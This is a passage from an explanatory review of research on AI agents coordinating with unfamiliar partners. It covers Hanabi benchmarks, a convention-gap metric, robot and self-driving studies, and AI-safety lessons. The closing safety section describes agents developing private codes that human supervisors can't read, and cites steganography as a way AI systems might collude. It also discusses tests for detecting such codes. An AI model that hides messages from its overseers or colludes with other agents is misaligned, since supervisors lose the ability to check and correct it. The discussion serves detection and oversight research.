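The penalty D is zero when the two policies agree, and grows when the proxy gives a low probability to moves that people often make. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, practice produced proxies that played badly, or in ways that didn't suit people.

With it, the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 in self-play, and no proxy lost all its lives in more than 0.34% of games. The two-player proxies still picked the exact human move 63% of the time, only 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the pure imitators. They also gave hints about as often as people do, and had about as much information as people do about the cards they played.

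To prevent overfitting, the designers keep the proxies on their own server. A team registers its experiment in advance and gets 1,000 games. It may train on only 3,079 human games, since the designers want methods that can learn from little data. These are the baseline scores published in 2025, with the mean first and the median second:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 / 22 | – |
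| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 / 20 | 11.89 / 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 / 16 | 11.55 / 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 / 19 | 12.87 / 18 |
| Imitation, then practice with the penalty | 12.76 / 15 | 14.03 / 16 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 / 14 | 6.34 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 / 0 | 14.62 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 / 0 | 14.38 / 18 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 / 0 | 3.31 / 0 |
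| For comparison: the proxies themselves | 22.76 / 23 | 20.86 / 21 |
| For comparison: best response to an imitator of all the games | 22.59 / 23 | 18.80 / 19 |

Off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies' own score without any human data. This is the best evidence that a method designed for cross-play can produce a good partner for human-like players. It beat the methods that learned from human data, but only because those methods had so few games to learn from. An agent trained with an imitator of the full dataset scored 1.5 points more than off-belief learning.

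Fictitious Co-Play did poorly, although it trained with 144 partners saved from 36 training runs. Variety among self-play partners evidently doesn't teach an agent the conventions that people use in Hanabi. Other-Play's median is five points above its mean, so its typical game went well but a large minority of games went very badly. The DeepSeek-R1 scores come from only 100 games, and the model is old by 2026 standards. The baselines don't include high-entropy training, which has the best cross-play scores in Hanabi.

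An optional second task asks agents to predict what people will do in games the agents haven't seen. Of the two-player baselines, the pure imitation agent predicted people's moves best but was the worst partner. The agent trained to respond to an imitator had one of the worst prediction scores but came second in play. An agent can therefore be a good partner without playing like a person, as long as it responds well to what people do.

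### One community's conventions

All the games in the dataset follow the H-Group conventions, a written system that players on hanab.live teach each other. The paper introducing the challenge argues that the games still show a range of styles, because the conventions are a collection of techniques that players combine in various ways. But someone who learned Hanabi from the rulebook with family would share few of those techniques.

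Off-belief learning scored 16.00 with Cui and colleagues' Clone Bot and 21.04 with the newer proxies. Part of this difference may come from the different conventions on the two websites, and part from the practice that made the newer proxies less erratic. An agent's score can therefore change by five points depending on which human proxy it is tested with.

A more basic limitation is that no people played with the proxies in the 2025 study. The proxies' designers acknowledge this, calling direct play with people the ultimate validation and leaving it to future work.

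### Measuring what a hint conveys

A score with a proxy shows whether two players cooperate, but not how. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a way to measure how much better players do than the literal content of their hints would allow. For each card played, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the hints, the visible cards and the make-up of the deck. Then

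convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue, and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. After subtracting the copies that the player can see, eight possible cards remain: one red 2, two blue 4s and five that would fail. The predicted failure rate is therefore 5/8. If people play such cards and nearly always succeed, they must be getting more information from their partners than the hints literally state.

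Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, players rely only on the record of the game, and a partner's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond which cards it touches. But a positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because it also appears when a partner tends to point at playable cards.

The table compares levels of off-belief learning in self-play with 155 people, who made 9,017 plays in 425 two-player games on hanab.live.

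| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

People played cards that looked riskier than the agents' cards but seldom failed. If they had always played the card with the lowest predicted risk, they would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as they did.

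A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 averages about 24 points, while the people in this sample averaged 18.5. The sample came from a community that teaches conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap.

### Hints that point to a different card

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, which has the same lead researcher, breaks the gap down by situation. Where people and agents use the same conventions, people are about as close to level 2 as to level 5. Most of level 5's gap comes from the simple rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable, which people follow about equally successfully.

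The largest difference concerns hints about one card that players use to get a partner to play another. In a technique called the *finesse*, the partner plays the card in an agreed position in their hand. The researchers found 193 plays in which a person received a colour hint about one card and immediately played another that they had never received a hint about. If the hints had conveyed only their literal meaning, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

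When people played one card straight after a colour hint about another, their gap was 61 percentage points, compared with 14 for level 5. Such plays made up 2.6% of people's plays and 0.3% of level 5's. The pattern also appeared in the human games that the challenge released, which share no records with the first sample.

The researchers suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express this sort of hint. It starts from a random player, whose hint about one card reveals little about the others, and each level builds on the one before. Adding levels might therefore never produce a finesse. Nobody knows how many points are lost without this convention. Its gap is a poor guide, because conventions can replace each other. When the researchers blocked level 5's eight most important kinds of convention-based play one at a time, the losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight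 together lowered the score by 1.84.

### Do the proxies use these hints?

If human proxies don't respond correctly to the finesse, they will make agents that lack it look better than they are. The researchers trained an imitator on 1,700 of the challenge's public games and had it play with a level-5 agent. The imitator reproduced the common rule about colour hints. But when it played one card after a colour hint about another, its gap was −6 percentage points, compared with 61 for people. It also failed 95.5% of the time when it played its newest card without any hint about that card. An imitator of the level-5 agent, trained on a similar amount of data, kept the main features of that agent's play.

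They conclude that imitation preserves frequent conventions and loses rare ones. That is plausible, but the choice of partner makes the test hard to interpret. Level 5 hardly ever uses the finesse, so a player who expects one will often misread its hints. Even an imitator that had learned the finesse perfectly might therefore do badly with level 5. People have the same trouble with programs. In the human-AI games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, when people played cards that no hint had touched, they failed 84% of the time, more than the 72% expected from literal information.

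A fairer test would pair the imitator with people who use the finesse. The challenge's own proxies may have kept more of the human conventions than the imitator did. They learned from about 60 times as many two-player games before training further with reinforcement learning, and the researchers found that an imitator of level 5 improved as its training data grew. However, they did not measure the proxies themselves.

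### People playing with programs

Fukushima and colleagues' human-AI data come from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues. In that study, 228 people played a total of 2,040 games, each with one of three hand-written programs chosen at random. Outer gives informative hints regardless of what the person will do with them. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a specific action from the person. Full does this too, and also interprets the person's hints as instructions.

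| Partner | Predicted failures of people's plays | Actual failures | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

People took similar risks with all three programs but failed about twice as often with Outer. Two people made over half the plays, but the difference doesn't depend on them. Of the 64 people who played with both Intentional and Outer, 58 had a larger gap with Intentional. The average score was 12.1 with Intentional and 2.9 with Outer.

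Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other programs' hints. But only 44% of the cards it pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When people responded to its hints by playing a card, the play failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for the other programs. People seem to assume that a hint has a purpose, even when the program chose it without one.

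One lesson from zero-shot coordination is that literal signals are the safe choice between agents that read them literally, as in Cat and Dog. But a person may read more into a literal signal than the agent meant, much as a level 5 agent does with a level 1 agent's signals. To be a good partner to people, an agent has to consider what they will infer from its actions, including things it did not mean to tell them.

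### What the score leaves out

Critics of Hanabi also object to its fixed score. One complaint is that a single number misses things people value in a partner.

The best-known evidence is *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021). People played with SmartBot, the hand-written program, and with an agent trained by Other-Play. The researchers recorded the scores and asked people about teamwork, trust, how well they understood each agent and which one they preferred. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure. Lucas and Allen, one of whom worked on the study, say that people had "strong adverse reactions" to the learned agent.

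People thus preferred a program that had done very badly with unfamiliar agents in 2019 to one trained for cross-play. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that cross-play scores predict which partners people prefer. But it concerns only one early method, Other-Play, which also did unusually badly with Clone Bot. The study is worth repeating with high-entropy and off-belief agents, whose hints may be easier to follow.

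People's opinions of an agent sometimes match its score. In the 2026 Overcooked trial with 73 people, the agent that scored highest also got better ratings. People may also judge an agent by how human it seems. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2019 Hanabi study by Liang and colleagues, with 246 completed surveys. In that study, 41% of partners took the agent for a person when it chose hints for what a listener would infer from them, compared with 24% when it chose hints for the amount of information they carried.

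Which team looks better can also depend on the scoring rule. If teams that lose all three lives score zero, the people in the 2017 games averaged 7.2 with their AI partners, while pairs of rule-based programs in Fukushima and colleagues' simulations averaged 10.7. If teams keep the points they had before losing, the people and their AI partners averaged 12.1 and the pairs of programs 11.7. Neither rule is wrong, but comparing the teams under only one could easily lead to too strong a conclusion.

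Researchers can address this complaint by reporting the median as well as the mean, counting disastrous games, asking people which partners they prefer, and calculating the convention gap. Once they know that people dislike unpredictable partners, they can also train agents to be more predictable. None of this requires an agent to work out what a particular person wants.

### When the partner's goal is unknown

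The other complaint is that people outside games seldom state their goals completely, so an agent has to infer them. A cook may want to avoid the hot stove, finish early or teach a beginner, and may not say so. Better performance measures don't solve this problem if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

Even Hanabi players may not all pursue the official goal. After Fukushima and colleagues removed suspected bots from their recent hanab.live games, 425 games had ended normally and 164 had not. Some players probably lost their connection, and some may have stopped because no more points were available. Others may have quit once a perfect score was out of reach, which Bard and colleagues had seen people do. A partner who assumed that everyone was maximising the average score would misunderstand players who quit for that reason.

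Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) address part of the problem in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. They model a person as maximising a hidden reward that differs from the official one. In Overcooked, the hidden reward might include a bonus for handling onions or a penalty for carrying plates. The method generates many such rewards, trains a partner for each, and then trains an agent to work with all of them. This can prepare the agent for partners whose actions look inefficient by the official score. The agent scored higher than the rival methods with real people, who also rated it the most helpful.

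But the agent in this method still tries to maximise the official score. It learns to work around a partner who likes handling onions, and it never has to judge whether that preference should change what counts as success. A home assistant would often have to make this judgement, because the person it helps decides what a good result is. When the designer has set the goal in advance, high scores in cross-play, with proxies or even with people can't show that an agent can make this judgement.

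## Have the methods worked in robots and vehicles?

A home robot that knew exactly what its owner wanted would still have to move around the kitchen without getting in the way. Hanabi offers no practice at this, because its players take turns choosing one of 20 moves and can think for as long as they like. A robot sets a direction, a speed and a force many times a second while the person is also moving, and it locates the person using only sensors that are sometimes wrong.

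The complaint that Hanabi's actions are discrete therefore covers three differences: robots and vehicles move continuously, act at the same time as others, and rely on noisy sensing. No one appears to have published a test of a Hanabi method on a physical robot working with people. One such method had modest success with simulated household robots. There is more evidence from simulated cars, where the best results rely on an idea that researchers have also used in Hanabi but mostly credit to another game.

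### Which parts of the methods need a list of moves?

Cross-play works with any kind of action, because it only requires two policies and a score. Other-Play can also work without a list of moves, as long as a program can apply the relabellings. For example, a program can mirror steering 10 degrees left into steering 10 degrees right. The version with learned relabellings does need a list, because it starts by swapping pairs of moves.

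High-entropy training relies on the likeliest move also being the one with the highest expected score, as it is in Hanabi. Programs that control motors often choose from a bell curve instead, with a centre m and a spread σ. The entropy of the curve is

H = ½ log(2πeσ²)

The formula doesn't contain m, so a bigger bonus widens the curve without specifying where its centre, the most likely action, should be. Suppose a robot can get past a pillar only by steering about one unit left or right. With a narrow curve, training settles on one side. Once σ is greater than about 1, the robot gets past most often with the curve centred on 0, because the curve then covers both sides. If the robot then always takes its most likely action, it drives straight into the pillar.

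A designer can avoid this by dividing the range of movement into steps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An arm with seven joints and ten settings for each has ten million combinations. A program can choose each joint's setting separately, but then it can't easily express that two joints should move together.

Off-belief learning is the hardest of the methods to transfer. In Hanabi, its random reference policy still plays a card, discards one or gives a hint on every turn. Random jolts to a robot's joints mostly cancel out, so the belief model would learn about a partner that jitters in place. The method also needs partners to take turns, so a designer would have to impose an order on their movements many times a second.

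### Two robots in an apartment

*Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (Szot, Jain and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing a Hanabi method on robots. Two simulated robots work together in a furnished apartment to set a table, tidy the house or put away groceries. Each robot sees through a depth camera on its head and can sense its partner's distance and direction, but not what the partner intends to do. If they collide, the attempt fails.

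One method tested was TrajeDi (trajectory diversity), which Lupu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains a group of partners and rewards them for choosing different actions, then trains an agent to work with all of them. In Hanabi, agents trained this way did better with new partners than self-play agents did. Szot and colleagues' own method, Behavior Diversity Play, instead rewards partners for bringing about situations that reveal which partner is acting.

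The table shows how often agents completed each task with partners they hadn't trained with. Eight of these partners were learned agents, and three followed fixed scripts and didn't try to avoid collisions. In population-based training, agents learn by playing with each other in random pairs. The last column shows results for the same method with complete information about the apartment instead of a camera.

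| Task | Fictitious Co-Play | TrajeDi | Behavior Diversity Play | Population-based training | The same, with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 37.5% | 32.5% | 46.4% | 30.3% | 50.4% |
| Tidy the house | 34.1% | 63.6% | 66.7% | 56.9% | 68.1% |
| Put away groceries | 30.0% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 56.1% | 77.0% |

TrajeDi scored three points below the best method at tidying, a difference that means little with only three training runs per method. It did much worse at the other two tasks. When setting the table, a TrajeDi agent and its partner were about 1% slower than one robot working alone. Szot and colleagues argue that rewarding different actions suits robots poorly, because different actions can have the same result. For example, two partners may take different routes to the fridge but always fetch the same bowl.

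The last two columns show how much poor sensing reduces performance. Population-based training gained 11 to 21 percentage points with full information, so a robot that coordinates badly may simply lack information about the room.

This experiment doesn't answer the objection about continuous movement. The learned policy picks from a list of skills, such as "navigate to the fridge", and the simulator carries out each skill perfectly. The robots act at the same time and see imperfectly, but they still choose from a list of options, as Hanabi players do.

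### Sofas and spacecraft

In *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two agents push, turn and carry objects through narrow passages in a two-dimensional physics simulation. (The Kang who worked on state blocking is a different person.) The agents control their movements directly, each setting a distance, an angle and whether to grip at every step.

The researchers tested CoMeDi, a zero-shot coordination method that also trains varied partners but is not one of the main Hanabi methods. They paired it with programs that imitate people. On a map where the agents must hand over an object, it delivered 63% of the load with familiar imitators and 38% with unfamiliar ones. On a map where the agents must turn a large object through several gaps, the figures were 47% and 26%. The researchers' own method, which learns from recorded human pairs, fell from 79% to 71% on the first map and from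 60% to 39% on the second.

They blame the rewards that continuous control requires. Agents rarely finish such a task by luck, so they need points for small steps, such as bringing an object closer to its goal. These points lead all the training partners to move in similar ways. One partner may go left and another right, but both grip and turn in nearly the same way, so an agent that trains with them isn't ready for a person who moves differently. Rewarding only finished deliveries would leave partners freer to move in different ways, but agents trained like this didn't learn reliably. Researchers don't face this choice in Hanabi, because agents can learn from a point for each correctly played card.

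Timing causes problems even when the controls are simple. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) splits the controls of a simulated lunar lander between two players. One switches the main engine on or off, and the other fires a left thruster, a right thruster or neither. There are only six combinations, but the game runs at 50 frames a second and neither player can land alone.

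Ordinary trained agents pressed the side thrusters 6.1 times a second when they flew alone, while 20 people in an informal trial pressed them 0.9 times a second. So Simmons and colleagues built partners with human limits. These partners see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, take about 70 milliseconds more to act, and miss small changes in speed and tilt. They pressed the thrusters 1.6 times a second.

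All four kinds of agent, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored lowest with these slower partners. Agents trained with slow partners averaged 203 points with new slow partners and 267 with ordinary ones. The slow partners also differed from each other far more than the ordinary ones did. Testing an agent only with quick, precise programs can therefore make it look more ready to play with people than it is. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with every kind of agent and check whether the agents rank in the same order as in cross-play. They didn't include any of the main Hanabi methods.

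### When movement costs energy

Having a body can also make coordination easier. Some gestures take more energy than others, whereas a red hint in Hanabi uses one hint token, just as a blue one does. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) uses these energy differences in a physics simulation where agents signal by moving their joints. If both agents know how much energy each gesture takes and how common each message is, they can use the lowest-energy gestures for the most common messages.

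Suppose one message comes up 70% of the time and another 30%, and two gestures take 1 and 3 units of energy. Using the easier gesture for the more common message takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 units on average, while the opposite code takes 2.4. Two strangers can each work out that the first code takes less energy. But if each gesture takes 2 units, both codes average 2, and the strangers have no basis for choosing between them. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) points to Other-Play as a remedy for such ties, but its experiments use an abstract signalling game in which the number of steps taken represents energy.

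No people took part in either study. The idea may be harder to use with them, because an arm movement that tires a person may take a motor almost no energy.

### Cars that stay close to human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that cars trained by self-play have no reason to prefer one side of the road. Other-Play could stop them from relying on a side by randomly mirroring the road. But real drivers have already chosen a side, and a new car has to use the same one. This may be why researchers have turned to human data instead of methods that remove conventions.

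Cornelisse and Vinitsky first trained an imitator on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained cars by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitator, the same device that keeps Hanabi's human proxies close to human play. The cars act at the same time, but each chooses from a grid of 651 combinations of acceleration and steering. In the main test, a trained car drove among cars that repeated their recorded movements. These are the results in 10,000 new traffic scenes:

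| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded cars | Goals reached among recorded cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

As in Hanabi, agents trained by plain self-play did worse with partners that weren't copies of themselves, and their cars had three times as many collisions. The penalty roughly halved collisions when the cars drove among recorded ones. Cars trained with it were no safer than the imitator, but they reached their goals far more often. Recorded cars can't brake or swerve in response to other cars, so real drivers might have prevented some of the collisions.

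A follow-up suggests that private conventions were only part of the problem. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used 20 billion simulated steps of training, compared with about 140 million in the earlier work. Even without human data, cars now collided in 1.0% of scenes among copies of themselves and 2.7% among recorded cars. The two studies used different simulators and tested different selections of cars, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the earlier failure probably came from too little practice, as it did in Overcooked.

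Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced the collisions for which the trained car was at fault from 2.1% to 0.7%. A rival system that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. But the human data also made cars leave the road more often, so the share of trips without either failure hardly changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. The clearer safety improvement was that collisions became milder. The share of at-fault collisions involving a change of speed above 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%. In the 200 hardest scenes, cars trained with human data were still at fault in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. All of these results come from simulation, and Cornelisse and colleagues say that how well they carry over to real roads is an open question.

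The penalty has more than one source. In 2019 Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich combined self-play with observed behaviour to teach agents existing social conventions. In 2022 researchers used similar penalties in the strategy game Diplomacy, and a team led by Hengyuan Hu, which included several of those researchers, used one in Hanabi. The driving researchers mostly credit the Diplomacy work, but they take the diagnosis of private conventions from Hanabi. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also suggest cross-play between separately trained cars as a future test.

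### Physical robots

Physical robots have worked with unfamiliar partners, though not by using a Hanabi method. In *HOLA-Drone* (2024), small drones used the researchers' own algorithm to chase targets with drone teammates that were new to them. No people took part.

In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) had a person and a robot play a maze game together. The person rotated the maze about one axis and the robot rotated it about the other, so neither could solve it alone. The robot learned to play within 30 minutes, but it trained with the same person it played with, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would play with a stranger.

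In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 adults used speech and pointing to look for hidden objects with a robot. They succeeded in 96% of 75 trials. The robot responded wrongly to 46 of 469 human inputs, but its learned policy accounted for only about seven of those errors. Most of the others came from misheard speech, misread gestures or the people themselves. Although the task was physical, the robot and the person took turns, as Hanabi players do.

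Other papers mention robots only as proposed applications. Kang and colleagues introduce state blocking as research on an ability critical for assistive robotics and autonomous systems, and Anwar and colleagues open with their example of rescue robots. Both teams tested their methods only in simulated games, so neither paper shows that the methods work in robots.

### What a physical test would have to measure

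In one possible experiment, a person and a robot would carry a table around a pillar that they can pass on either side. Researchers would train several policies by plain self-play and several by Other-Play, which would mirror the room at random. All the policies would use the same robot, sensors and motor skills. Each person would try every policy, in random order. First attempts would show how well the robot works with a stranger. Researchers would have to score later attempts separately, because people learn.

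The score should include more than whether the table arrives. *Moving Out* offers a useful measure of whether two partners help or hinder each other. If f₁ and f₂ are the forces they apply and d is a direction of length 1 along the line between them, the measure at each moment is

|(f₁ + f₂) · d| / (|f₁| + |f₂|)

It equals 1 when both push the same way along that line and 0 when their efforts cancel out. Researchers would also need to record how long each partner waits, how hard any collision is and which policy people prefer.

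Researchers would then have to find the cause of each failure. A robot that turns left while the person turns right may have learned a different convention, but it may also have misjudged the person's position or reacted too late. To check, they could compare what the robot sensed with an accurate recording of the room, then give the policy the correct information and see whether it still turns left.

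They should also vary how early the robot has to choose a side. If it can wait until it senses which way the person is pulling, plain self-play might do as well as Other-Play, because the robot wouldn't need a convention.

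## Which findings matter for AI safety?

If a robot and a person carrying a table turn opposite ways around a pillar, they may only drop the table. On a road, the same kind of mistake can block an ambulance, even if every driver wants to let it through. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call such failures *miscoordination*, in which agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. They distinguish this from *conflict*, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and *collusion*, in which agents cooperate when people don't want them to.

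Research on Hanabi suggests three lessons for AI safety: that developers should test agents with unfamiliar partners, that they should watch for signals people can't read, and that agents should choose a safe action over a convention their partner may not share. There is a serious objection to each lesson, and because Hanabi tests only for miscoordination, none of them covers agents with different goals.

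### Accidents between agents that agree

Most AI safety research is about making a single system reliable and getting it to do what people want. Two systems can each meet that standard and still fail to coordinate with each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats cooperation as a subject of its own. One of its examples is a self-driving car that has to travel in a close convoy with another brand of car, warn the cars behind it about debris, and make clear why it has stopped in a narrow car park.

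Hammond and colleagues produced such a failure with language models. They trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving conventions, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. Working from another model's written descriptions of traffic scenes, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that two sensible conventions can be dangerous together, but it is weak evidence of how often such clashes will happen, because the researchers taught the models contradictory rules.

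There is also a real case, though its cause is unclear. On 6 December 2025, three driverless Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, so residents couldn't drive out. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that two of the cars appeared to have hit each other and the third seemed to have stopped when it sensed them. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that a Waymo spokesperson confirmed the incident and said it involved a multi-point turn on a congested street.

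The cars belonged to one company and had no reason to compete, yet they got in each other's way. That makes the incident closer to a self-play failure than to a failure between strangers. None of the reports shows that the cars followed conflicting conventions, and one car may have misjudged a distance. Hayler and colleagues cite an earlier video from July 2024 of two Waymo cars failing to coordinate. They link it to the problem of deciding who goes first, which their Narrow Tunnel game isolates. Their language models almost never failed that game, so success in it may be weak evidence of how cars would coordinate on a real street.

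Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. If two agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce a plan and the other can follow it. The risk should last longest where agents have only a split second to act or where communication is impractical. But greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse. So far, though, more capable language models haven't consistently coordinated better, as the results in Cat and Dog showed.

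### Testing with unfamiliar partners

A chess program can become very strong by playing only against itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Hammond and colleagues point out that partners with a shared goal have no such guarantee, because there may be many good ways to cooperate that are incompatible with each other. A high self-play score is therefore much weaker evidence of competence in a cooperative task than in chess.

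The 2019 collapse in Hanabi cross-play was an early example of agents trained by plain self-play failing with unfamiliar partners. Such agents have since failed in the same way in Yōkai, Overcooked and simulated traffic. Dafoe and colleagues report a similar problem with self-driving cars, which did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction.

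Hayler and colleagues suggest that AI companies may tune a model to work well with copies of itself, because one copy can hand parts of a task to others. They also note that the coding program Cursor combines agents based on different companies' models. A model that works well with its own copies could misinterpret another company's model, and tests with copies alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

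Agents with identical goals will often have been trained or tested together. Hammond and colleagues think identical goals are most likely when one person or company sets several agents to work on a task, and that owner can train and test the whole team together. Unfamiliar agents are more likely to work for someone else with slightly different goals. If so, Hanabi's combination of unfamiliar partners and a perfectly shared goal may be uncommon outside the game.

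Cursor is an exception because agents from different developers work for the same user. Traffic is nearly an exception too, because both drivers care far more about avoiding a crash than about getting slightly ahead. A team can also change after its tests if its owner updates only one agent. In all these cases, tests with unfamiliar partners are worth the effort.

Such tests should also report the worst pairings, because an average can hide them. Finding no bad pairings among the tested partners doesn't guarantee that the AI will coordinate well with a new one.

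### Signals that people can't read

The second lesson is that agents trained together can pass information in messages that look ordinary to the people supervising them. One of the 2019 Hanabi agents used a colour hint to mean "discard your fourth card", but anyone reading the game record would have seen only a true, legal hint about the cards' colour.

Dafoe and colleagues raise a related concern about agents that develop their own language. Such languages can work well between machines but typically lack features of human language, such as building complex meanings from simpler parts, so people would struggle to check what the agents were telling each other. These findings date from 2020 or earlier and concern agents that started without any language.

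The argument is considerably weaker for language models because they start with human language. Two agents that exchange English sentences have less need for a code, and the person supervising them can read what they write. The Hanabi agents also had nobody to hide from, and developed private meanings because these helped them score. Researchers later worked out some of the meanings from records of play. These private signals are thus evidence that training can produce a code by accident, but not that agents will try to escape supervision.

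An accidental code could still hinder a supervisor. If training rewards two language models only for finishing a task together, they may gradually give ordinary phrases extra meanings. They could also do this deliberately. Hammond and colleagues list steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, among the ways AI systems might collude.

Hanabi research offers some tools for finding such codes. If an agent's messages help its training partner but not an agent from a separate training run, the partners may be relying on a private meaning. The convention gap could also help, but calculating it requires knowing the exact literal meaning of each message and the probability of each hidden card. Nobody can calculate it as precisely for an English conversation about a software project.

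Even after private conventions are removed, people may not be able to follow agents' messages, because agents may share habits that no person has. If the purpose is supervision, tests need to include people who read the messages and predict what the receiving agent will do. If people keep predicting wrongly while the agents continue to succeed, that would be a warning sign that people can't follow the messages.

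### The price of a safe choice

The third lesson comes from Cat and Dog, where Alice should pay to reveal the pet unless she is confident that Bob will read the light her way. The same reasoning applies more generally. Suppose a convention earns G if the partner shares it and loses L if the partner doesn't, while a safe action earns S either way. An agent that thinks the partner shares the convention with probability p should use it only if

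pG − (1 − p)L > S

which means that

p > (S + L) / (G + L)

In Hayler and colleagues' version of Cat and Dog, revealing the pet takes 5 points off the score. G and L are both 10 and S is 5, so the threshold is 0.75. If a wrong guess lost 1,000 points instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.995. An agent therefore has to be surer before it relies on a convention when the possible accident is worse. Hayler and colleagues think too much caution is the lesser fault, but they call avoiding it an open problem.

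The formula assumes that a safe action exists, but on a road there may not be one. A car that stops because it doesn't know which way to pull over can block the ambulance just as much as one that pulls over to the wrong side. In San Francisco, the third Waymo car may have avoided a second collision by stopping, but it shut residents in. Two cautious agents can also wait for each other indefinitely, as some language models did in Brittle Bridge.

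Caution also makes an agent easier to exploit when goals differ. Human drivers who know that a self-driving car will always give way can push in front of it. A Hanabi player has no reason to take advantage of a careful partner, because both receive the same score, so we can't learn from the game how cautious an agent should be around people who might exploit it.

The lesson may be more useful to people who design the environments agents work in than to those who train the agents. Alice has a safe option only because the game's designers gave her a way to reveal the pet. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents in safety-critical work may need agreed rules for communicating. A standard way for a car to signal "I'm stopping, go round me on the left" would raise S in the formula, so an agent would give up less by playing safe.

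### What a shared goal leaves out

All Hanabi players share one score, and the rules forbid false hints, so an agent may misunderstand its partner but never has to judge whether the partner is lying or will keep a promise. Dafoe and colleagues describe Hanabi and Overcooked as games of pure common interest and call for more work on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment matter.

They give the example of a driver who wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver might make room, but only if the first will keep crossing instead of staying in front. The second driver may understand the request perfectly and still have no reason to believe that the first will keep moving. A method that helps Bob interpret Alice's signals doesn't help him decide whether to trust her.

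Doubts about a partner's goals can cause harm even when both players like the same outcome best. Dafoe and colleagues show how with a small game. In the version below, Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Alice refuses** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Bob does better by cooperating whatever Alice does. If she knows this, she cooperates too, and each of them gets 1. But suppose she doesn't know his payoffs and thinks he will refuse with probability q. Her expected payoff is then 1 − 1.1q if she cooperates and q if she refuses, so she refuses if q is above about 0.48. Bob cooperates anyway, so she gets 0 and he gets 0.5. This mistake can't happen in Hanabi, because Alice knows from the rules what Bob wants.

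When agents' interests conflict, good coordination isn't enough. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which groups of language models managed shared resources, such as fish in a lake. Each agent could gain by taking more, but the resource collapsed if the group took too much. Even the most advanced of the 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. These models are old by 2026 standards, but a perfect Hanabi score from a newer model still wouldn't show that it would avoid overfishing.

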